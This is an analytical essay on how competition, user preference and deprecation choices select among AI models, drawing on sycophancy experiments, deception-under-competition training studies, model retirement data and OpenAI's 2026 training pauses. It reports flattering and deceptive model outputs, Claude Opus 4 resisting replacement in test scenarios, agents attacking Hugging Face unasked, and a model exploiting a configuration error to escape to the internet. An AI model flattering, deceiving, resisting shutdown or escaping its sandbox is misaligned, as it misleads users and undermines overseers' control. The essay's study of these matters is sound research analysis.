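| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

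People preferred to return to the flattering model, which also made them less willing to repair the quarrel. They did not see its answers as flattery, and called it objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one. Stanford University (2026) explained that the models seldom told people they were right and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model wrote that his actions seemed to come from a "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

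If people did as they said, a modest preference could have a large effect. Suppose 90 per cent of a flattering model's users come back each week, compared with 85 per cent of an honest model's. After ten weeks, the flattering model would still have about 35 of every 100 original users, and the honest one about 20. But the participants stated their intentions after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they returned.

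The comparison also exaggerates how much people value flattery over honesty. In the live experiment, the critical model was instructed to treat the person's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. A fair-minded model, which sometimes agrees, might have been rated nearly as highly as the flattering one, or higher. Participants rated the flattering model's quality only 0.46 points above the critical model's, which implies averages of about 5.6 and 5.1 out of 7, so they evidently thought fairly well of the critical model even after it had blamed them for eight rounds.

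The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 includes a third experiment, with 801 people. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who read the flattering reply felt 43 per cent more in the right and were 21 per cent less willing to make amends, and whether they believed a person or an AI had written it made no significant difference. This repeats the main result with new participants, but it comes from the same team and uses the same kind of quarrel.

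In July, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University commented on the paper in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. According to Simanaitis (2026), Meng called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers agreed that any single human standard for comparing models with people is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect a different amount of agreement in each role. Strangers on Reddit are probably harsher than a friend would be, so the choice of standard affects how sycophantic the models seem, but it does not affect the experiments, which compared two models with each other.

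### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether models would become less honest if training rewarded them only for winning. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, who told their models to flatter, El and Zou told theirs to stay truthful.

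For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people, each with a different invented biography, who chose the message they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choices. In one method they used only the winning messages, and in the other they also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments. Each step therefore selected among messages and then changed the model that wrote them.

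The trained models then competed against the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories per task. In the table below, a gain of 6.3 points means the trained model won 56.3 per cent of the time. Another AI model, GPT-4o, counted the deceptive messages, which were pitches that misdescribed the product, and statements or posts that contained false information.

| Task | Model | Trained on | Gain in wins (points) | Deceptive messages | Relative change |
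|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Winning messages | 0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57% |
| Sales | Qwen | Messages and comments | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama | Winning messages | 6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% | +6% |
| Sales | Llama | Messages and comments | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winning messages | 2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22% |
| Elections | Qwen | Messages and comments | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% |
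| Elections | Llama | Winning messages | 4.2 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections | Llama | Messages and comments | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winning messages | 5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% | +139% |
| Social media | Qwen | Messages and comments | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama | Winning messages | 2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% | −15% |
| Social media | Llama | Messages and comments | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

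Deception rose in ten of the twelve cases. Populist language in elections and encouragement of harmful acts on social media rose in every case with this simulated audience. The paper concludes that competition increases success but worsens behaviour. Its title refers to Moloch, a figure for rivalries that leave everyone worse off.

The pairs in the table support a weaker conclusion. In sales, Qwen became much more deceptive but gained almost nothing from it, while Llama won much more often and became only slightly more deceptive. The paper's summary obscures this by combining results from different models and training methods. It pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in misleading pitches, but these come from two different ways of training Llama.

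Most of the deceptive messages were also too rare to account for the wins. Llama's misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or by about three pitches in 1,024. Even if those three had won every vote, they would have added less than a fifth of a point to a gain of nearly six points. Most of the gain came from something else, perhaps livelier wording, and the extra falsehoods seem to have been a side effect. A few of the increases in deception could be chance, such as the rise in Qwen's misleading pitches from about 9 to about 15 in 1,024. The rise in its false social media posts, from 17 to 49, is too large to be chance.

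El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. On average, populist language again increased, by 19 per cent, as did misleading pitches, by 18 per cent. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell by 6 per cent. If the effects of competition differ this much between two audiences played by the same model, they may differ even more between simulated audiences and real ones.

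The researchers tested one result on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained on messages and comments, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to its 55.9 per cent in simulation. So the gain in persuasion carried over to real readers, at least for descriptions of electronics. The experiment did not test whether people would notice the false claims or care about them.

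El and Zou's simulated customers never received the product, so they could not check claims about it. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the problem, and that a simulated audience may favour messages that resemble its own style.

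### When people choose reliability

A real customer can return the watch case. In the test on people, participants chose the product with the trained model's description 56.2 per cent of the time. If buyers returned a little over 22 per cent of those products and none of the others, the trained model's advantage would disappear. Sellers who lose money on returns would then have a reason to choose the more truthful model, and the developer would have a reason to build it.

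Developers can also learn about quality from ratings. OpenAI kept using thumbs-down ratings because they usually mean that something is wrong with an answer, and a developer that ignored them would miss many ordinary errors. In El and Zou's experiments, Llama produced fewer false social media posts after training and won more often, so an audience can reward accuracy. The reaction to GPT-4o also suggests that users' judgments reflect quality. The people in the A/B test had liked the new version, but within days enough users complained publicly about its flattery that OpenAI withdrew it.

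Users complained only because the flattery was blatant. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments saw milder flattery and mistook it for objectivity. Selection by users may therefore remove the crudest flattery and leave the kind that people do not notice. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might change if the product made sycophancy visible, for example with a warning, but they did not test this. They doubt that the market alone will correct the problem, since the users who would have to object enjoy the praise.

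Developers can also select for good behaviour regardless of what users prefer. They can reject versions that fail a safety test, or hold back a finished model on safety grounds. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune one of OpenAI's models on campaign statements, the company's system refused the job because of the subject, though it had no similar rule against training a model to sell products or attract attention. Some of these policies cost a company little. OpenAI has promised to stop a release over bad behaviour even when users like the model, and a promise like that means most when keeping it costs money.

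How well customers select for reliability depends on whether they find out about a fault and whether it harms them. A programmer whose code fails knows within minutes that the model made a mistake, and can switch to another. In El and Zou's experiments, one trained model wrote a social media post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the news report had said at least 78. Readers of such a post will probably never find out about the error. The man who pretended to be unemployed may well have liked the answer he got, but the person it was most likely to harm was his girlfriend, who was not rating the model.

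## Deprecation as the end of a model

Users can abandon a model, but it keeps running until the people who serve it switch it off. How final the shutdown is depends on what happens to the weights, and whether it counts as selection depends on why they did it.

### Four kinds of ending

A company can remove a model from its app while still selling access to it through the API. It can also remove the model from the API, after which requests for it from customers' software return an error. It can stop running the model entirely, and it can delete the weights.

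Anybody who still has the weights can reverse the first three. Removal from the API also has exceptions. OpenAI may let developers pay for machines that keep a model running after its official shutdown, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that Amazon's Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own shutdown dates for Claude. Deletion is permanent once the last copy is gone. Repeating the training would produce different weights, because training usually starts from random numbers.

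A developer that has released a model's weights can shut down its own service, but it cannot recall the copies that other people run on their own hardware. The model ends only when every holder has deleted the file.

Closed models often leave the app long before they leave the API, as the dates for four OpenAI models show.

| Model | Days from release to removal from ChatGPT | Days from release to API shutdown |
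|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 641 | 976 |
| o3 | 497 | 604 |
| GPT-5 | 190 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 118 | 504 |

The 641-day count comes from Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. The rest follow from dates OpenAI has published, including those in its *Model release notes* and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The API shutdowns are scheduled for December 2026 to April 2027. GPT-5.1 lasted less than four months in ChatGPT and should last more than sixteen in the API, so its lifetime depends heavily on which ending one counts.

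### Notice periods and lifetimes

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It emails customers using the model and recommends a replacement. For each new model, it lists the earliest possible retirement date, one year after release. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster retirement. Its stated reasons for retiring models have included improving reliability and making it simpler to choose a model, according to an email to developers that a user posted as *Deprecation notice*.

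The notice OpenAI gives does not always match its policy. It gave six months' notice of GPT-5's API shutdown but three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. OpenAI's deprecation list gives no reason for the difference. One complaint on the company's community forum was that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Anthropic publishes enough dates to compute how long its models last. Eleven retired versions of Claude have a date in their names, usually a little before release. The median time from that date to retirement was 427 days, or 14 months. The shortest was exactly a year, and the longest was 774 days, for Claude Haiku 3. The three models of the Claude 3 generation, from early 2024, lasted 17 to 25 months, while the five retired models dated 2025 lasted 12 to 14 months. The range for the 2025 models will probably widen, because Haiku 4.5,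 from October 2025, was still running in early December 2026 with no retirement date.

Notice periods have also become shorter. Anthropic announced the retirements of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months ahead. Since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement it has announced, close to the minimum.

### When retirement is selection

Retiring a model selects on a trait only if the developer would have kept an otherwise identical model that differed in that trait. A farmer who slaughters every hen at eighteen months is not selecting by doing so, even if the hens that replace them lay more eggs. The improvement came from the farmer's choice of which hens to breed.

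Suppose a company runs four chatty models and six terse ones, retires each at fourteen months, and replaces them all with terse ones. The chatty share falls from 40 per cent to zero because of what the company chose to build, since both kinds lasted equally long. If it had kept the terse models for twenty months and retired the chatty ones at fourteen because they were chatty, retirement would have selected against chattiness. An outsider can therefore look for selection through retirement by comparing the lifetimes of models released at about the same time.

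Anthropic seems to have retired some models by age. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 differ in size and price, but they have the same date in their names and Anthropic retired both 397 days after it. By contrast, the three Claude 3 models date from within eight days of one another, yet Sonnet lasted 508 days, Opus 676 and Haiku 774. The middle-sized model went first and the smallest last, so neither age nor size explains the order. Anthropic also retired Haiku 3 two months after its successor, Haiku 3.5. Customer demand may explain the differences, but Anthropic gave no reason.

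A successor's release can also trigger a model's retirement. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, the day Mythos 5's guaranteed year began. If the company always replaces a preview with the finished version, it would have deprecated a more honest or more popular preview on the same day, so the retirement did not select for any trait.

Retirement for low usage is harder to classify. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT because of their "limited usage". If OpenAI would have kept a popular model of the same age, its rule selects for whatever makes people use a model. People may use a model because its answers are good, but also because of its place in the menu, which is not a trait of the model. Companies can also select on cost, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API.

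OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their parent models. If a thousand companies have fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the best and worst of their versions will stop on the same day. OpenAI is also phasing out this way of producing new models from old ones. After 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform.

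A model can also end because its descendant has replaced it. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, and those deaths don't count against their fitness. Suppose a company runs 10,000 instances of a model. It fine-tunes the model into a successor, moves every customer to the successor and soon runs 30,000 instances of it. The old model has no instances left, but its lineage has tripled. Selection took place when the company chose this model as the parent over the other candidates.

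Outsiders can seldom tell whether a retired model's line has ended or continues in a successor trained from its weights. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the replacement for Opus 4.5, which it will retire in January 2027. Customers can learn from this where to move their software, but not whether Opus 5.5 started from Opus 4.5's weights.

### The removal of GPT-4o and its return

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by Wu's count it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from the app. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. Old conversations opened in the nearest version of GPT-5. The company wanted to remove the model menu, which confused people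 and left many on the default.

The protest began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4o would return for paying users and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the removal of GPT-4o. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One user had named it Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". In 13 per cent of posts, users described depending on the model for work. One creative business, for example, had built its routines around the model's answers. The two groups overlapped, and most posts were in neither.

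Lai also asked what turned private disappointment into a demand for rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9 per cent of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", the share was 51.6 per cent. Grief and talk of friendship were not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. This suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model added to the anger. However, the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and someone who is already angry may use both kinds of language.

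After GPT-4o's return, OpenAI confirmed in September that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. In a public Q&A in October, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults, at least for the time being.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. GPT-5 was retired the same day. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and adjustable warmth. Business customers could still use GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April, and two dated versions remained in the API and are due to shut down in January 2027.

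The figure of 0.1 per cent understates how much people wanted the model. Only customers who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it in a submenu for each new chat, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users was 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o. Few people change the default. The share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model on a given day rose from 7 to 24 per cent within days of GPT-5 starting to choose models automatically, according to figures from Altman quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI had said usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed, but the company also controlled much of what determined usage.

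The Journal also reported, citing people briefed on the decision, that OpenAI found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. The announcement left out this reason. A judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, breakdowns and a killing among ChatGPT users. The Human Line Project, a support group, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. However, the group seeks out such cases, and GPT-4o was the default for most of the period, so it would appear in most cases even if it were no worse than other models.

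The protest was larger the second time. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, in 38 languages, and the busiest days came around the retirement. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 per cent cited the lack of an adequate substitute. Only 2 per cent of all interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives. Demands that OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility were more common than requests for access to the model. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini and had checked only part of the sorting, on 200 posts, so the percentages are approximate. They also describe only 6,270 accounts, whereas 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users would have been several hundred thousand people.

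### Attachment as a survival trait

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, makes the common claim that "models that keep users engaged survive." VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a critic's version of it. In the critic's view, GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it changed their behaviour and led them to resist its retirement, and the movement to save it was a symptom of this.

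The August reversal supports the claim, since users' attachment brought GPT-4o back and it stayed for another six months. People inside OpenAI told the Journal that the model's appeal had helped the company grow. But OpenAI also brought back o3 and several other models, though the protest centred on GPT-4o. o3 stayed in ChatGPT until 26 August 2026, more than six months longer than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 stayed until 27 June. If attachment were a strong survival trait, GPT-4o should have outlasted both.

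GPT-4o's warmth probably won it defenders and also produced the dependence and lawsuits that gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw it. By the test above, the retirement looks partly routine, because OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day and neither had caused a scandal. If the Journal's sources are right, it was also partly selection against warmth, since OpenAI would have been slower to remove a less warm model.

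User attachment can drive evolution only if it helps models survive longer and is also heritable, so that the successors of models people love tend to be loved too. Many users called GPT-5 cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with its successors and concluded that their empathy had not changed. If the paper is right, the models' empathy carried over and users were missing something else, such as a familiar manner.

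The return of warmth in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 does not prove inheritance either, because OpenAI says it added the warmth in response to complaints. A fair test would need many pairs of parent and child models. Researchers could give randomly chosen people an unnamed model for a month, measure how many want to keep it, and do the same for the models that developers later built from it. If parents that score 10 points above average have children that score 6 above average, the slope of child scores against parent scores is 0.6, and the trait is strongly heritable. If developers add warmth to every new model, the children's average rises, but the children of cold parents score as well as those of warm ones. The slope is then zero, and the trait has spread without being inherited. Open models would suit this test because their family trees are partly public.

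A model's character may also pass to later models through text. *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* reports that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had not been trained as an assistant, fairly spontaneously took on the persona of Jabberwacky, a chatbot from the 1990s. It likely learned the persona from old web pages in its training data, though one case does not show how often this happens. The #keep4o posts are also public, and later models may learn from them how GPT-4o wrote and why people missed it.

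### Anthropic's commitments

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also promises to interview each model before retirement about its development, its use and any preferences it has about future models. The company stores the transcript with the weights but does not promise to act on the model's answers.

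Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers lose the chance to study old models beside new ones. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it did things that Anthropic calls misaligned. Anthropic tries to train this behaviour away, and also hopes that retiring models more gently will give them less cause for it.

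The company first tried the procedure on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users who had grown fond of a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for those users.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that the model would still be available to all paying users of the Claude app, and by request on the API. In its interview, the model had said it would like to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review but do not edit. Anthropic admits that a model's answers in these interviews depend on the context and on whether it believes the interview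 is genuine, so they are weak evidence of any lasting preference.

Opus 3 is the clearest case of selection on a trait among these retirements. Anthropic kept it available after retirement and named the traits behind that choice, including honesty, emotional sensitivity and a playful, philosophical manner. Claude Sonnet 3, which has the same date in its name, got no such treatment when Anthropic retired it six months earlier, before the commitments existed. Continued access does not pass Opus 3's traits on to later models, and whether any later Claude takes after it depends on choices that Anthropic has not described.

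Anthropic made no promise to do the same for other models. It says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. In the discussion under *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a commenter doubted this, noting that OpenAI keeps about a hundred models in its API. That shows a richer or differently organised company can pay the cost, but not that the cost is small. In December 2026 Anthropic still said only that it hoped to make past models public again.

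### Stored weights and seed banks

A company can bring back a retired model if it has stored the weights, much as a seed bank keeps seeds of crop varieties that farmers no longer grow in case somebody needs them. Suppose a stored model has a 2 per cent chance of being brought back each year. Its chance of being brought back within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The model's realised fitness may be zero for all ten years, but its expected fitness stays above zero until somebody deletes the file.

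Seeds in a seed bank slowly die, so the bank has to grow new ones from time to time. A model's weights stay the same if somebody keeps making good copies, though the chips and software that run them go out of date. A seed bank keeps many slightly different seeds of each variety, whereas all copies of a weights file are identical. Breeders take an old variety out of storage to cross a useful trait, such as disease resistance, into a modern crop. A developer could do something similar by running the old model privately and training a new one on its answers, so a stored model can have descendants without being released again.

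The larger difference is who controls access. Many seed banks send samples to breeders and researchers elsewhere, and keep duplicates at other banks. Anthropic alone decides whether to run its stored weights, and its promise to keep them ends if the company does. In nearly a thousand of the posts that Wu collected, people asked for something more durable, such as fixed versions, local copies or open weights. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, people could keep running the model after any later retirement, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw it from the people it had harmed.

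## When developer choice follows competition and when it overrides it

A developer decides which model versions to release, which to drop, and whether a stored model ever runs again. Because rivals compete for its customers, some of these choices may only carry out what the market would have done anyway. A developer's choice follows competition when it favours the same models as users, customers and investors do, and overrides competition when it favours different models.

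### A test for overriding

A developer's choice follows competition if the developer would have chosen differently had the commercial reward pointed the other way. For example, a company might withdraw a flattering model that is losing customers. The choice followed competition if the company would have kept the model had flattery been winning customers. If it would have withdrawn the model anyway, it had its own reason, which coincided with the commercial one.

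The commercial reward for a decision sometimes reverses, and the developer's response is evidence of whether the decision depended on that reward. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it after customers protested, so that decision changed with the reward. If a company kept a strict safety rule through a year when customers liked it and a year when it cost sales, that would be evidence that the rule did not depend on the reward.

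The reward has to include more than this quarter's sales, because a company that gives up revenue now to avoid a lawsuit or keep its best engineers is still following competition over a longer period. But a broader definition of the reward also makes it easier to explain any choice afterwards as self-interest. Explanations based on fitness can be circular in the same way, and the remedy in both cases is to make predictions in advance. Here, that means stating what the company stands to gain and predicting what it will do before it chooses.

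### Alchian's argument and Winter's objections

Competition can shape an industry even if no company responds to rewards. The economist Armen Alchian made this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He pointed out that firms cannot maximise profit when they do not know what their decisions will lead to. But firms that make money survive and firms that lose it disappear, whatever they intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Eventually the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an economist who knew where the stations were could have predicted this without knowing why anyone chose a particular road.

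Similarly, suppose ten AI companies each toss a coin to decide whether to tune their models for engagement, which means training them to keep people talking. If the companies that do so grow faster, most people will eventually use such models, even though no company tuned for engagement in order to grow. Alchian added that firms copy successful rivals, which speeds up the process. He claimed only that the survivors did better than their actual rivals, not that they were the best possible firms.

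Sidney Winter found in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and later work that the argument depends on several conditions that markets may not meet. One is that a profitable firm has to keep doing what made it profitable. If a company succeeds because of one decision that it never repeats, its growth doesn't spread the behavior that made it succeed. This is Lewontin's condition of heredity applied to firms, and Richard Nelson and Winter later treated a firm's routines, its settled ways of doing things, as its genes.

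For competition to spread profitable policies, the firms that use them also have to grow. Some profitable firms pay their profits to shareholders instead of reinvesting them, while a firm that loses money can grow on investors' funds, as OpenAI does. New firms may bring back bad practices as fast as competition removes them, and competition cannot favour a policy that no firm has tried.

Winter's point about rules matters most for AI safety. Competition acts on what firms do, and two firms with different rules may do the same thing for years. One company might have a rule to stop training if a model tries to escape, and another a rule to carry on. Until a model tries to escape, both companies train at full speed, so competition can't favor either one because of its rule. The first company's rule slows it down only once a model tries to escape, which is when the company may be most tempted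 to drop the rule.

Selection therefore acts at two levels. Managers and users choose among the models inside a firm, while the market changes the relative size of the firms. A firm may become more careful while the industry becomes less careful, because that firm is shrinking relative to the others.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two levels:

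$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is a trait of each firm, such as the share of its traffic it serves from an engagement-tuned model, and *w* is the factor by which the firm grows. A bar means an average over firms, so *Δz̄* is the change in the industry's average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when firms with a high *z* grow faster. *Δz* is the change within one firm, and *E* also means an average over firms. The first term on the right is the effect of some firms outgrowing others, and the second is the effect of firms changing what they do.

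Suppose two firms of equal size each cut their use of the engagement-tuned model by five percentage points during a quarter.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-tuned share at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Growth factor over the quarter | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.175 |
| Engagement-tuned share at the end | 15% | 75% | 46.9%, weighted by size |

The average of *w* × *z* is (1.10 × 0.20 + 1.25 × 0.80) / 2 = 0.61. The product of the two averages is 1.175 × 0.50 = 0.5875. The covariance is the difference, 0.0225. Dividing it by the average *w*, 1.175, gives 0.019, so competition adds 1.9 points. Both firms cut *z* by 0.05, so the second term is −0.05 × 1.175 / 1.175 = −0.05, and the firms' choices remove 5 points. The average *z* falls by 3.1 points, from 50 to 46.9 per cent.

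Counting the traffic directly gives the same answer. If each firm began with 100 units, A ends with 110, of which 16.5 come from the engagement-tuned model, and B ends with 125, of which 93.75 come from it. The model's share is therefore 110.25 of 235 units, or 46.9 per cent.

The firms have to keep cutting to hold the average down. If they stop after one quarter and go on growing at the same rates, the average climbs to 48.8 per cent in the second quarter and 50.7 per cent in the third. By then growth has offset the 5-point cut, although both firms still serve less of their own traffic from the engagement-tuned model than at the start. To hold the average at 50 per cent in the first quarter, each firm would have had to cut by 1.9 points.

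The same division applies within a firm. B's customers may have been moving towards the engagement-tuned model while its managers sent traffic elsewhere. If customers added 2 points and managers removed 7, B's figures would show only the net drop of 5, and an outsider would underestimate the managers' effect.

The equation gives the direction and size of the effect at each level, but because it holds for any set of numbers, it does not explain the causes. B may have grown faster simply because it writes better code, and the firms may have made the cut out of conscience or on a lawyer's advice. The test is still needed to explain why a firm acted against the market.

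### The price of holding back alone

If A keeps growing by a factor of 1.10 a quarter and B by 1.25, the ratio of A to B is multiplied by 1.10/1.25 = 0.88 each quarter. After four quarters the ratio is 0.88⁴, or 60 per cent, of its starting value. If both start at 100 units, A reaches 146 and B 244, and A's share of the two falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent.

A is still 46 per cent larger than it was a year earlier, so its staff may not notice a problem until they have to pay for the next model. Training a competitive model costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. If the cost equals the income from 50 units of traffic, it takes 34 per cent of A's income and 20 per cent of B's. A then has to release a weaker model or skip a generation, and its growth slows further.

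Whether a developer can keep overriding the market therefore depends on what reduces the gap in growth, or lets the developer live with it.

A company with cash in reserve can sustain restraint for longer. If restraint costs it $2 billion a quarter and it has $20 billion to spare, it can continue for ten quarters, though it will still be losing ground. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's share-sale filing in October showed $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. The company had also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, roughly six times its cash on hand, on the assumption that it would keep growing. Its reserves may therefore not sustain restraint for as long as their size suggests.

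Loyal customers make the gap smaller. If half of the customers who would have left A for B stay, and A grows by a factor of 1.175 a quarter instead of 1.10, it keeps 78 per cent of its size relative to B after four quarters instead of 60. But loyalty protects a company whatever it does, so customers who stay despite a slower release may also stay despite a dangerous one.

The gap can disappear if rivals work under the same rule. When every firm has the same *z*, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, because competition has no difference to act on. A common rule can even serve each firm's interest. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious safety incident at any AI company could damage the whole industry. Suppose an accident at any one of four equal firms would cost each of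 them $10 billion, and $4 billion of extra testing at a firm makes an accident there 20 percentage points less likely. The testing saves the firm that pays for it $2 billion on average, so it isn't worth doing alone, but it saves the other three $6 billion in total. If all four test, each spends $4 billion and saves about $8 billion.

Such a rule also has to be enforced, because each firm would do even better if the other three tested and it did not. A firm outside the agreement grows because it gets the benefit without testing.

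Liability for harm can make engagement tuning unprofitable. If an engagement-tuned model brings in an extra $1 billion a year, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a court will make the company pay for the harm it does, the tuning loses money on average once the likely payment exceeds $10 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause and may not be able to insure itself adequately, which gives it a reason to be careful.

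The effect weakens for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A 1 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage is an expected loss of $50 billion to the world, but at most $10 billion to a company worth $1 trillion. The company would therefore spend too little on preventing such a disaster.

Buyers who see harm can put pressure on a developer faster than a court can, because they can cancel the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may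 name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits care about.

When liability or visible harm makes care profitable, a careful developer is following competition. Its care is also likely to last longer, because even a new chief executive with no interest in safety would have a commercial reason to continue it.

### OpenAI's pauses

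In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, although nobody had asked them to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and was moving resources towards safety. OpenAI said it paused training meant for products for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

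A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

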